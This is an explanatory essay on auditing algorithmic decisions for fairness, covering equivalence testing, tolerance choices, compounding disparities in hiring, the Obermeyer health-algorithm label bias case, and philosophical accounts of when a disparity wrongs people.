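- If the whole interval lies inside the band, the data support the claim that the gap is acceptable.
- If the whole interval lies outside the band, the gap is too large.
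- If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the data can't settle the matter and the auditors need more.

With this tolerance, the loan decisions pass, but the hiring decisions can't be judged without more data. An ordinary significance test would have flagged the difference in loans but not the one in hiring. The insurance claims also pass, which shows that a tolerance in percentage points can miss a doubling of the refusal rate, just as a ratio of approval rates can.

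*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends this approach, called equivalence testing, to regulators. It comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two products work alike and can't just report that a trial found no difference. A company would likewise have to show that its disparity is within the tolerance. It could not pass just because it had too little data, which can happen with a significance test.

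They tried the method on car insurance quotes from 34 insurers in Illinois for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with no accidents, in 923 postal areas. After adjusting for the average cost of claims in each area and for whether it was in Chicago, they found that premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where at least half the residents were not white. The data describe areas rather than individual customers, and the industry disputes whether average claims are a good guide to each insurer's risks.

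Huang and Hooker required the price gap to be within 5% of the average premium, or about $18.50, and also within a band based on the four-fifths rule, which allows one price to be up to 25% higher than another. All 34 insurers failed, but half would have passed under the four-fifths band alone, which would permit a surcharge of about $92 on the average premium of $370. Their published intervals for 17 insurers fall inside that band, 9 fall outside it and 8 cross its edge.

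How much evidence a test should require before reporting a violation depends on how the result will be used. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. Certification requires strong evidence because it is meant for formal findings, where a false accusation would do serious harm. Screening is meant to give early warnings, so it allows more false alarms to miss fewer problems.

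In their simulations, which divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, the method that caught more violations also raised far more false alarms. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, so that none was in violation, the certification method wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive screening method did so in 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance by a fifth of a standard deviation, certification caught 12% of the violations and screening caught 46%. A company could sensibly use screening to decide where to look, but a regulator should not publish screening alerts as findings. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) adapts tolerance tests for auditors who collect results step by step because they can query the system only a limited number of times.

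Tang and colleagues also reanalyzed ProPublica's COMPAS data, in which precision was slightly higher for black defendants than for white ones. They calculated with 90% confidence that the true gap was at least 2.5 percentage points. That is enough to conclude that the gap exceeds a tolerance of 1 point, but not that it exceeds a tolerance of 3 points.

Even the violation of the 1-point tolerance is less certain than it looks. Tang and colleagues calculate the bound as if the precision for white defendants were known exactly, but it is estimated from only about 850 flagged people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 points at 95%. The violation would then hold at 90% but not at 95%, although they report it at both.

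### Where tolerances come from

Statistics can show whether a gap exceeds 5 points, but someone has to decide whether 5 points is too much. Sometimes the company whose system is being tested makes that decision.

The American company Anterior sells software for prior authorization, in which a health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The software either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for differences in error rates.

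The error rates were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the gap ran from −1.7 to 0.7 percentage points, well inside the band. The results for age and socioeconomic status were also inside the band. For race, the company had only 920 usable cases. The simple comparison stayed just inside the band, but the intervals crossed its edge after adjustment for differences in the insurers' guidelines and patients' other characteristics. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly called this result inconclusive instead of claiming that the software treated the groups equally.

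Their tolerance of 5 points is harder to defend. The only reason they give is that smaller differences aren't considered material in this kind of work. Since the software is wrong in about 6% of cases, a gap of 5 points could mean 600 errors in 10,000 cases for one group and almost 1,100 for another, nearly twice as many. The measured gaps for sex and age were small enough that the company could have chosen a tolerance of 2 points and reached the same conclusion about them.

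The error rate also combines mistaken approvals with unnecessary referrals to a reviewer. A mistaken approval gives a patient coverage that the guidelines did not support, while an unnecessary referral may delay treatment. If one group had mostly mistaken approvals and another had mostly unnecessary referrals, their error rates could be equal even though the second group waited longer for treatment.

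Other tolerances have similarly thin justifications:

| Tolerance | Who chose it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates within 80% of the highest | American employment regulators | Precedent and tradition, according to Wilson and colleagues |
| Prices within 5% of the average premium | Colorado's insurance regulator, in a draft rule for life insurance | Huang and Hooker borrow it for car insurance, and say that a basis in the cost to consumers would strengthen it |
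| A change of no more than 10% in the apparent effect of a risk factor when ethnicity enters the analysis | Huang and Hooker | Their own judgment that smaller changes are economically trivial |
| Error rates within 5 points | Anterior, for its own software | The smallest difference considered material in its work |
| Precision within 1 or 3 points | Tang and colleagues | Examples to illustrate the method |

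Huang and Hooker used the 10% minimum to test whether an area's risk rating was partly standing in for its residents' ethnicity. They found statistically significant signs of this at all 34 insurers, but only 16 exceeded the minimum.

A better argument for a tolerance would start with the consequences of the gap. An insurer could work out how many extra patients a year would face a delay if the gap were 1, 2 or 5 points, how long they would wait, and how the wait might affect them. It could then decide how large a gap would make it change the software, and publish that figure and its reasoning before the test. Others might still reject the figure, but they could see which assumption they disagreed with.

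### When small gaps multiply

A tolerance that suits a single decision can be too generous if people face many such decisions. Suppose a company hires in eight stages, from an online form to a final interview, and group B's pass rate at every stage is 97% of group A's. Each stage easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratios multiply, and 0.97⁸ is about 0.78, so the process as a whole fails. If 80% of group A's candidates pass each stage, the company hires 168 of every 1,000 applicants from group A and 131 of every 1,000 from group B.

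Testing every stage more strictly is not always practical. To keep the final ratio at 95%, the company would need a ratio of about 99.4% at each stage. With pass rates near 80%, that allows a gap of only half a percentage point, and an auditor would need nearly 50,000 people in each group for a gap that small to be statistically significant. It is much easier to compare the people who applied with the people who got the job.

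That comparison also avoids assuming that the disadvantage is the same at every stage. If an early stage is harder on group B, the members who pass it may be unusually strong candidates. They could then do better than group A at later stages, which would make up some of the loss. The multiplication assumes a constant disadvantage, and only the company's records can show whether that assumption is correct.

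### One tool, many employers

Decisions can also accumulate when many employers buy the same tool. Bommasani and colleagues studied this with records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other companies. The records, from December 2018 to December 2022, cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the games of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose play resembled the employees'. The researchers could not see the final hiring decisions. They treat everyone the model did not recommend as rejected, because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications and employers were unlikely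 to read them all.

Across all positions combined, the recommendations pass the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants'. If the models had recommended both groups for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, almost 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

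These figures are already corrected for the number of tests. With hundreds of positions to check, some will fail by chance, and without the correction the share of positions failing for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. The researchers still expect to have missed some disparities, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race and they left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants.

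Separate results for each type of job are more relevant to applicants than the total. Stanford HAI's summary *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely recommends them for finance jobs. The two patterns could cancel out in the total, but that would not help someone who wanted to work in finance.

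The summary's claim that the tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence. The study did not compare the models with human recruiters assessing the same applicants, so it can't show whether the employers would have done better without the models. It also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues then looked at individuals instead of groups. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among people who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. Chance would produce some of these results. If every decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of about 42%, roughly 3% of applicants would be rejected all four times, and far fewer than 1% all ten times. The researchers calculated this more carefully using the actual rejection rate for each position, and found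 that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would predict, however many positions they applied to.

This is partly because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so different models scored the same performance. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model. Someone who applied to two employers that shared a model was assessed only once, but might have believed they had been assessed twice.

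It is less clear that the shared vendor explains all the extra rejections. Bommasani and colleagues compared them with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there were close to what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, so several employers can reject the same weak candidate without sharing any software. A comparison with real people applying to employers that used different tools would be more convincing.

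Applying more widely would help most people. The researchers took a random sample of 1,000 applicants and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Each of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52. Under more realistic assumptions about where people would apply, applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A recommendation would still only get an applicant considered by a recruiter.

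### Feedback over time

A gap can also grow because a system's decisions affect the data it uses next. Suppose a city makes 1,000 restaurant inspections a year in two districts, and 10% of the restaurants in each district break hygiene rules. In the first year it happens to make 520 inspections in the north and 480 in the south, and finds 52 and 48 violations respectively. If it moves 100 inspections a year to the district with more violations, by the fifth year it will make 920 inspections in the north and find 92 violations there and 8 in the south, even though the restaurants in the two districts are still equally clean.

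Whether the gap between the districts grows depends on the rule for assigning inspections. If the city divided its inspections in proportion to the violations it found, the original split of 520 to 480 would stay about the same. The city could remove the problem by comparing violations per inspection, which are 10% in both districts. Anyone who warns of a feedback loop should therefore be able to explain how one round of decisions changes the next.

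Hiring may contain a loop of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers are less likely to interview people who have been out of work for longer. An unfair rejection could therefore make the next one more likely, even from an employer that does not use the same tool.

*Male-Female Differences*, a 1996 paper by Martell, Lane and Emrich, is the classic illustration of how a small bias can accumulate. It describes a computer simulation of a company with eight levels that began with equal numbers of men and women. People left at random, and the company filled each vacancy by promoting whoever had the highest performance score on the level below. Men received a bonus of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so sex explained only 1% of the variation in scores. By the time the company had replaced all its original staff, women held about 35% of the jobs at the top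 level.

The simulation shows that a small bias can have a large effect if it accumulates. In the simulation, men get the same bonus in every round of promotions, and nothing counteracts it. In a real company, managers may rely less on stereotypes as they get to know people, or the company may notice the imbalance and respond. The bias may also get worse near the top, where performance is harder to measure. An auditor who calls a 1% effect serious because it will accumulate needs evidence that it does, such as promotion records for the same people over several years.

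## Tracing the cause and choosing a fair comparison

Two systems can show the same gap and need different repairs. Suppose a lender's model refuses 30% of women and 20% of men, and the lender has already decided that a gap of 10 points is too large to ignore. The fault may lie in the label, meaning the recorded outcome that the model learned to predict, but it may also lie elsewhere:

| Cause | How the gap arose | What would point to it | Sensible response |
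|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty label | Staff let men pay late without recording a default | Payment dates that disagree with the default records | Correct the records or predict something else |
| Unrepresentative sample | The lender's few past female customers mostly had low incomes | Predictions for women that improve as the lender adds more typical customers | Collect or reweight data |
| Real difference produced by past injustice | Employers underpaid women, who therefore default more often | Reliable records from elsewhere that show the same difference | Change the loan terms or the decision rule, since the data are accurate |
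| Use outside the intended setting | The lender uses a mortgage model for business loans | Good predictions for mortgages and bad ones for business loans | Rebuild the model or stop using it there |

If the bias comes from the label, collecting more records will repeat the same mistakes. Counting the women in the data is also not enough to tell whether the sample is bad. Baumann (2025) points out in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that having too few records from a group does not necessarily create a disparity if the missing people are a random part of the group, although it can make an existing disparity worse. A sample that contains only the group's poorer members can create a disparity by itself.

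### Health spending and health need

The best-known case of a faulty label comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments, and they use commercial software to decide who gets the limited places. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used one such tool's inputs, scores and outcomes at a large academic hospital to compare 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

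The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But it badly understated how sick Black patients were compared with white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

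Both findings can be true because, as Obermeyer and colleagues found, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They attribute this to barriers such as transport and work, and to poorer relations between Black patients and the health system. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate Black patients' needs.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is not an estimate of what a better tool would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the tool was meant to predict.

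A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same information with different labels, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
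| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new group had more of the illness the programme was meant to manage, but accounted for less of the spending. An insurer that only wanted to find expensive patients could still prefer the first model, so whether a label is faulty depends on what the system is for. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the decisive fault was the mismatch between cost and need, which a conventional validity check would have missed.

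The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York regulators then told UnitedHealth to either show that the tool, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

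Later researchers used the case to look for simpler ways to find and reduce such errors. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, asked what a hospital could do if cost were the only outcome it could train a model to predict. Using a synthetic version of the original data, they compared a model with 150 variables to one that used only the 128 describing current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients, however many patients were selected.

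Although more information usually improves a prediction, past spending improved the prediction of the wrong outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, developers should leave out a variable that is associated with the recorded outcome and the real outcome in opposite directions among otherwise similar people.

A hospital may not need much data to discover that its label is faulty. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. But Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 Dutch studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most had no subgroup analysis.

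### Bad records or an unjust past

Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the fault because they had records of both cost and health. A lender may have only its own record of who defaulted, so a gap between women and men could come from a real injustice or from faulty records. In a simplified version of the model in Baumann's thesis,

recorded repayment = effect of individual circumstances − hA − mA + chance

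where A is 1 for women and 0 for men, h is the real shortfall produced by injustice, and m is the recording error. The two middle terms add up to −(h + m)A, so the records can reveal only the sum. If women's recorded score is 10 points lower, h could be 10 and m zero, or the other way round. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) likewise notes that the two biases are mathematically equivalent when they affect the label. More records of the same kind would give a better estimate of the total but would never separate its parts.

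The right correction depends on whether more of the gap comes from a real shortfall or from wrong labels. Baumann tested several corrections on simulated data, where the true outcomes were known. When the shortfall was real, setting different cut-offs for the two groups could equalise whichever rate the correction targeted. When the labels were wrong, most of these corrections failed because they equalised errors measured against those labels, and an auditor who had only the labels would have called the result fair.

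Equalising selection rates and withholding group membership from the model each worked when the label was faulty. But the simulation favoured both methods, because it gave the groups the same underlying circumstances and shifted every record in the disadvantaged group by the same amount.

Withholding group membership from a model can also do harm. Suppose group B's university entrance scores average 50 points lower than group A's. If the test understates group B's ability by 50 points, a model given each applicant's group can learn to add those points back, but a model without that information can't. In Baumann's simulation of this case, removing group membership made predictions less accurate and created disparities that the original model did not have. If the 50 points instead reflect a real difference in preparation, removing group membership does not change the predictions, because the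 scores already capture the whole gap.

Inputs to medical algorithms have similar errors. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen and whose accuracy varies with skin characteristics. Choosing a better label would not correct those readings.

Investigators need evidence from outside the disputed records to tell the two explanations apart. The university could check whether students from group B get better grades than students from group A with the same entrance score, though this helps only if the grades are fair. For crime, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. The study found that Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than white people who did, because police were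 concentrated in certain places. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

Without such evidence, the system's owner should state which explanation the correction is based on and test what the correction would do if the other explanation were true.

### Adjusting for other factors

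Auditors often try to find a cause by comparing people who are alike in some other respect. Suppose a housing association uses a model to approve tenants, with 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 560 of 800 approved (70%) | 140 of 200 approved (70%) |
| Temporary job | 60 of 200 approved (30%) | 240 of 800 approved (30%) |
| Everyone | 620 of 1,000 approved (62%) | 380 of 1,000 approved (38%) |

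The overall gap is 24 points, but it disappears when the auditor compares people with the same type of job. Adjusting for job type can also reveal a gap. Suppose the model approves 70% of permanent workers and 30% of temporary workers in group A, but 60% and 20% in group B. If half of group A and three-quarters of group B have permanent jobs, the model approves 50% of each group overall, even though group B's approval rate is 10 points lower in both types of job.

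Something similar happened in the hospital data. Without adjustment, the tool seemed to favour Black patients, who had slightly higher scores than white patients on average and made up 19.2% of people in the programme but only 11.9% of the sample. The groups looked equal after adjusting for cost, but adjusting for illness showed that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

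Adjusting for a variable requires a good reason for choosing it. If temporary workers pay their rent as reliably as permanent workers, the housing association has no good reason to prefer permanent workers, and adjusting for job type hides an arbitrary barrier. If temporary workers fall behind more often, the association has a better reason for that preference. But local employers may have refused to give people in group B permanent jobs, and the model would then extend that discrimination to housing. The adjusted comparison is still useful for checking whether the model treats people with the same type of job alike, but it should not replace the unadjusted comparison of who gets a home.

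The choice is even worse if the adjusting variable comes from the organisation under investigation. Suppose the association's staff rate each applicant's "suitability" and consistently give group B lower ratings. Comparing only applicants with equal ratings would hide the staff's bias, because it would treat the ratings as facts about the applicants. Baumann describes a fairness criterion that requires equal selection rates among people with the same "legitimate" attributes, but the formula doesn't specify which attributes are legitimate, so someone has to decide that separately.

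Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, recommend drawing these assumptions as a causal diagram, with arrows showing what influences what. In their example about visas, an applicant's country influences their religion, and both may influence the decision. The diagram shows what adjusting for religion would remove, but the data alone can't prove the diagram right, because the records can look identical whether or not religion affects visas.

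Experiments that change only the name on a profile can help, but Kusner and Loftus warn that they may underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's background are as easy to change as a name. A sensible audit therefore reports the gap before and after adjustment, with a reason for adjusting for each variable.

### Biased compared with what?

A biased system may still be better than whatever would make the decisions without it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared several ways of filling the same number of places in the hospital programme:

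| How patients are chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, mostly reflecting doctors' decisions | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

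Compared with the doctors' choices, selection by predicted cost enrols slightly fewer Black patients, but the patients it enrols have more illness overall. Selection by predicted health does much better than predicted cost on both measures, which weakens any defence of predicted cost based on its comparison with the doctors. The hospital had given the doctors the tool's results, so their choices are not a purely human baseline. All but the first row are simulations, which leave out some practical reasons a patient might not enrol.

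Studies of child protection separate people's decisions from the algorithm's more clearly. *Better Together?* (2025) compared staff working alone, staff who saw an algorithm's score, and the algorithm alone. Staff who saw the score had smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and social class in whom they investigated than the algorithm alone would have had. Their decisions were also more equal than those of staff working without the score. The study observed both groups of staff but calculated what the algorithm would have done alone.

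*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes similar evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county selected Black and white children for investigation. Call screeners narrowed the gap to 9%. But the review also reports that judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that in sentencing, race helps predict when judges depart from an algorithm's advice, and Black defendants tend to get longer sentences. Some judges still make better decisions than the algorithm recommends.

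These results don't support a general claim that people are more or less biased than algorithms. Each organisation has to compare them on its own decisions, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model and its caseworkers. An employer choosing between a language model and its recruiters would need to have both assess the same résumés.

An algorithm can also be compared with a simple rule instead of with people's decisions. Allegheny County gave rental assistance to people facing eviction on a first-come, first-served basis, which misses people who don't apply. Baumann and colleagues built a model to find those most likely to become homeless. It beat simpler ways of setting priorities by at least 20%, and would have identified 28% of the people who became homeless after the existing process overlooked them. They found it fair across race and gender, and began a randomised trial in early 2025 to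 test whether using it to decide whom to contact helps.

A lottery is another useful baseline, because it gives everyone the same chance. Suppose a tax office can audit 100 of 1,000 businesses. Groups A and B each own 500, and 10% of the businesses in each group underpay. A lottery would on average catch 10 underpayers and needlessly audit 90 honest businesses, 45 in each group. A model might catch 30 underpayers and needlessly audit 70 honest businesses, 50 in group A and 20 in group B. The model would catch more underpayers with fewer needless audits, but honest owners in group A would still be better off with the lottery.

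Auditing nobody would spare every honest business but catch no one. Comparing the model with that option matters if the audits achieve little, because the burden they impose would be useless even if the model distributed it more fairly than people do.

"Less biased than people" is a sound defence of an algorithm when people would otherwise make the decisions, and when the comparison uses the same cases and measures the harm that matters. The comparison should also cover the system as people use it. *Man and machine* describes an experiment in which algorithmic advice reduced false positive rates for both Black and white defendants but had an unequal racial effect on those at high risk. Testing the algorithm alone would not have shown how people responded to its advice.

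Being fairer than human decision-makers is a weak defence of a model if a better system is available at a reasonable price. Even if the hospital's cost model had been fairer than its doctors, that would have been a poor reason to keep predicting cost when the hospital already had data on health. The defence is also weak if the people in the comparison produced the labels. A hiring model trained on managers' ratings can look accurate because it has learned the managers' prejudices, and scoring both the model and the managers against those ratings would reward agreement with the managers.

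Missing outcomes can also make the comparison misleading. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released. An evaluation that uses only released defendants therefore leaves out detained defendants, about whom the algorithm and the judges may disagree most. Even when a hiring model and human recruiters are equally biased on average, the consequences can differ, because applicants rejected by the model may face the same model at the next employer.

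## Deciding whether the difference harms or wrongs anyone

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a 2025 paper in *Bioethics*, describes a bank whose loan algorithm rejects members of one ethnic minority more often than other applicants. The gap disappears when auditors compare people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on these measures because of discrimination in education, housing and work, and they are less likely to repay. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased. Some think it isn't, because it predicts repayment accurately, and others think it is, because it widens an unjust gap in wealth.

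The bank has to ask whether its refusals harm or wrong anyone. More measurement won't settle this, because nobody disputes the size of the gap or its cause. A harm leaves someone worse off, while a wrong gives someone a justified complaint about another's conduct. An applicant who loses a job to a better candidate is worse off, but nobody has wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives an example of a wrong without overall harm. An employer fires a woman because he dislikes women, convincingly blames her work, and never reveals his motive. She soon finds a better-paid job, so he has not harmed her overall, but most people would think he has wronged her.

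### What could be wrong with the refusals

Philosophers have several explanations of why discrimination is wrong, and most fit a prejudiced employer better than an algorithm. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) reaches this conclusion about the three main kinds, which appeal to harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. He also calls the prospects of a single explanation "bleak", so the bank has to consider several possible complaints.

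The refusals may be wrong because they harm people who are already badly off. In earlier work, Lippert-Rasmussen argued that discrimination is wrong because of its harm, and that harm to the worse-off counts for more. Suppose 2,000 members of the minority apply each year and the bank refuses 40% of them, compared with 25% of other applicants. At the lower rate, 300 more of them would get loans. If 240 of those people would repay, the refusals deny them homes or businesses they could have afforded. The other 60 would default, so a refusal may spare them a debt they can't pay. On this account the refusals are probably wrong, but they might not be if the loans were expensive and default ruined people.

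The woman who found a better job is a hard case for this view. Its defenders can say that her employer has a bad character but did nothing wrong, or that he broke a rule that is worth keeping because discrimination usually does harm. Neither answer explains why she in particular has a complaint. Critics also object that a single decision makes no noticeable difference to inequality between groups. This objection is weaker for algorithms, because one algorithm can apply the same rule to thousands of people.

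The legal scholar Deborah Hellman looks instead at what an act expresses. In her view, an act demeans people if, given their group's history, it treats them as having lower moral worth and comes from someone with power over them. Refusing a loan because of low income doesn't express this, so the bank's refusals are probably not demeaning. They would be if the bank used ethnicity itself as a sign of risk, even if this improved its predictions and nobody there meant to insult anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection using the example of a tourist who uses a slur without knowing what it means. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist is not at fault for the mistake, it is hard to see why using it would be wrong.

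Hellman (2020) has a different explanation for cases more like the bank's. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* argues that people share responsibility for making an injustice worse if they use it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for treating the victim badly. For example, a life insurer might charge a woman more because her partner abuses her, which does raise her risk of dying. She then loses money as well as safety because of the abuse. The bank does something similar when it refuses people because of incomes that discrimination has lowered. More accurate data would not help, since the data are already accurate. Replacing income with credit history or marital status might not help either, because discrimination can affect those too. On Hellman's view, the bank has a reason to lend, but other reasons can outweigh it.

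This principle depends on why each applicant is poor. Suppose two applicants earn the same, one because employers discriminated and the other because a business failed. Hellman's reason for helping applies only to the first, and the bank rarely knows enough to tell them apart. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, looks at future consequences instead, and argues that inequality does more damage when it follows race than when it falls at random. Employers start to treat race as a sign of ability, people invest less in skills they expect nobody to reward, and disadvantage builds up in the same neighbourhoods and social networks. On this view, the bank's decisions would be objectionable even if it could predict every repayment perfectly. The bank needs only figures for whole groups to apply Eidelson's argument, but a refused applicant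 has less of a personal complaint under it.

Sophia Moreau, another philosopher of discrimination, describes three ways of failing to treat people as equals. Discrimination can keep a group in a lower social position, deny people something they need to take part in society as equals, or limit their freedom to make choices without always having to treat a trait such as ethnicity as a disadvantage. The refusals could keep the minority in a lower position by making its members poorer and less influential. Whether they deny people something they need depends on the loan, since a family may need a mortgage for a decent home but doesn't need a loan for a boat. They are less likely to limit people's freedom in Moreau's sense, unless members of the minority come to expect refusal and stop applying. Critics reply that the second and third failures seem to matter only because they help keep a group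 in a lower position. If so, Moreau still has to explain whether a low social position is wrong because it harms people or because it disrespects them.

A refused applicant might also complain that the bank judged them by what other people did. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the philosopher Frederick Schauer's reply that every judgment generalises. An employer who replaces a ban on smokers with an aptitude test still assumes that applicants will work about as well as other people with the same score. Majority applicants with low incomes could make the same complaint, so it can't explain what is wrong with the gap between the groups. It does support a demand for more precision when the bank could get it cheaply, for example by checking whether applicants pay their rent on time.

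Algorithms have no attitudes, as Binns notes, so looking for contempt or hostility in them does not help much. The bank's staff could still be at fault if they chose income as a criterion in order to exclude the minority, or if they learned of the gap and ignored it.

Binns thinks principles of equality are a better basis for judging algorithms. In a simple version of this view, the refusals are objectionable because they widen a gap in wealth, although egalitarians disagree about whether wealth, wellbeing or real opportunities should be equal. The usual objection is that equality can be achieved by levelling down. For example, the bank could make approval rates equal by refusing more majority applicants who would have repaid. This would help nobody, but anyone who values equality for its own sake has to call it an improvement in one respect. Moderate egalitarians accept this and say other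 values can outweigh the improvement.

### Where the verdicts differ

Changing the facts of the case makes it easier to see what each account depends on:

| Possible complaint | Bank uses income and credit history | Bank uses ethnicity itself | Same gap, but the group has no history of disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the worse-off | Probably wrong | Probably wrong | Weaker objection |
| Demeaning treatment | Probably no objection | Wrong | Probably no objection |
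| Compounding injustice | A reason against | A reason against | No objection |
| Moreau's three failures | Wrong if it keeps the group down or denies a necessary good | Wrong, and more likely to limit freedom | Wrong if it denies a necessary good |
| Not judging people as individuals | Every applicant can complain | Every applicant can complain | Every applicant can complain |
| Inequality | A reason against | A reason against | A reason against |

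These complaints also call for different remedies. If the problem is demeaning treatment, the bank can solve it by not using ethnicity. If the problem is harm, the bank might reduce it by offering smaller loans to people it would otherwise refuse, even if the gap in approvals for large loans stayed the same.

The accounts agree more when a system leaves people below an accepted minimum. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical algorithm that detects serious diabetic eye disease. Trained staff find 90% of cases, while the algorithm finds 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would reject it for creating an inequality. Someone who cares most about the worst-off could welcome it, and someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum would see nothing wrong.

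If the algorithm found only 89% of cases in the first group, all the patients in that group could object, because they would get worse care than doctors already owe them. The paper argues that regulators and campaigners should call an algorithm biased only when no reasonable person could disagree. Someone who rejects that restriction can still use the example as a first check, by asking whether the system leaves any group with less than it is already entitled to.

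Widening an unjust gap is not always wrong. Suppose fewer members of the disadvantaged group attend eye screening because they can't afford time off work, so that only 73 of every 1,000 referrals to a specialist come from that group. With the 97% algorithm, the same screening would produce about 79 referrals from the group and 1,030 from everyone else. The group's share would fall from 7.3% to 7.1%, but about six more of its members would see a specialist, so it would be odd to blame the hospital for widening the gap. The bank is harder to defend because it widens the gap by turning away people who are already worse off.

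### Grading the harm

The bank also needs to know how serious the harm is, because it will later have to compare it with the cost of a correction. Four questions help:

| Question | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | A small discount | A home, medical treatment or liberty |
| How many people lose out? | A few, once each | Thousands, or the same people repeatedly |
| Can they reverse the decision? | Staff correct mistakes within days | Nobody explains the decision, or the appeal comes too late |
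| Is the group already disadvantaged? | Its members can easily go elsewhere | Other institutions refuse them too |

The count of people harmed should include only those who lose something. In the bank's case, that count is closer to the 240 people who would have repaid than to all 300. The same decision can also matter more to some people than to others. Being refused a mortgage may delay one family's move by a month and leave another in unsafe housing.

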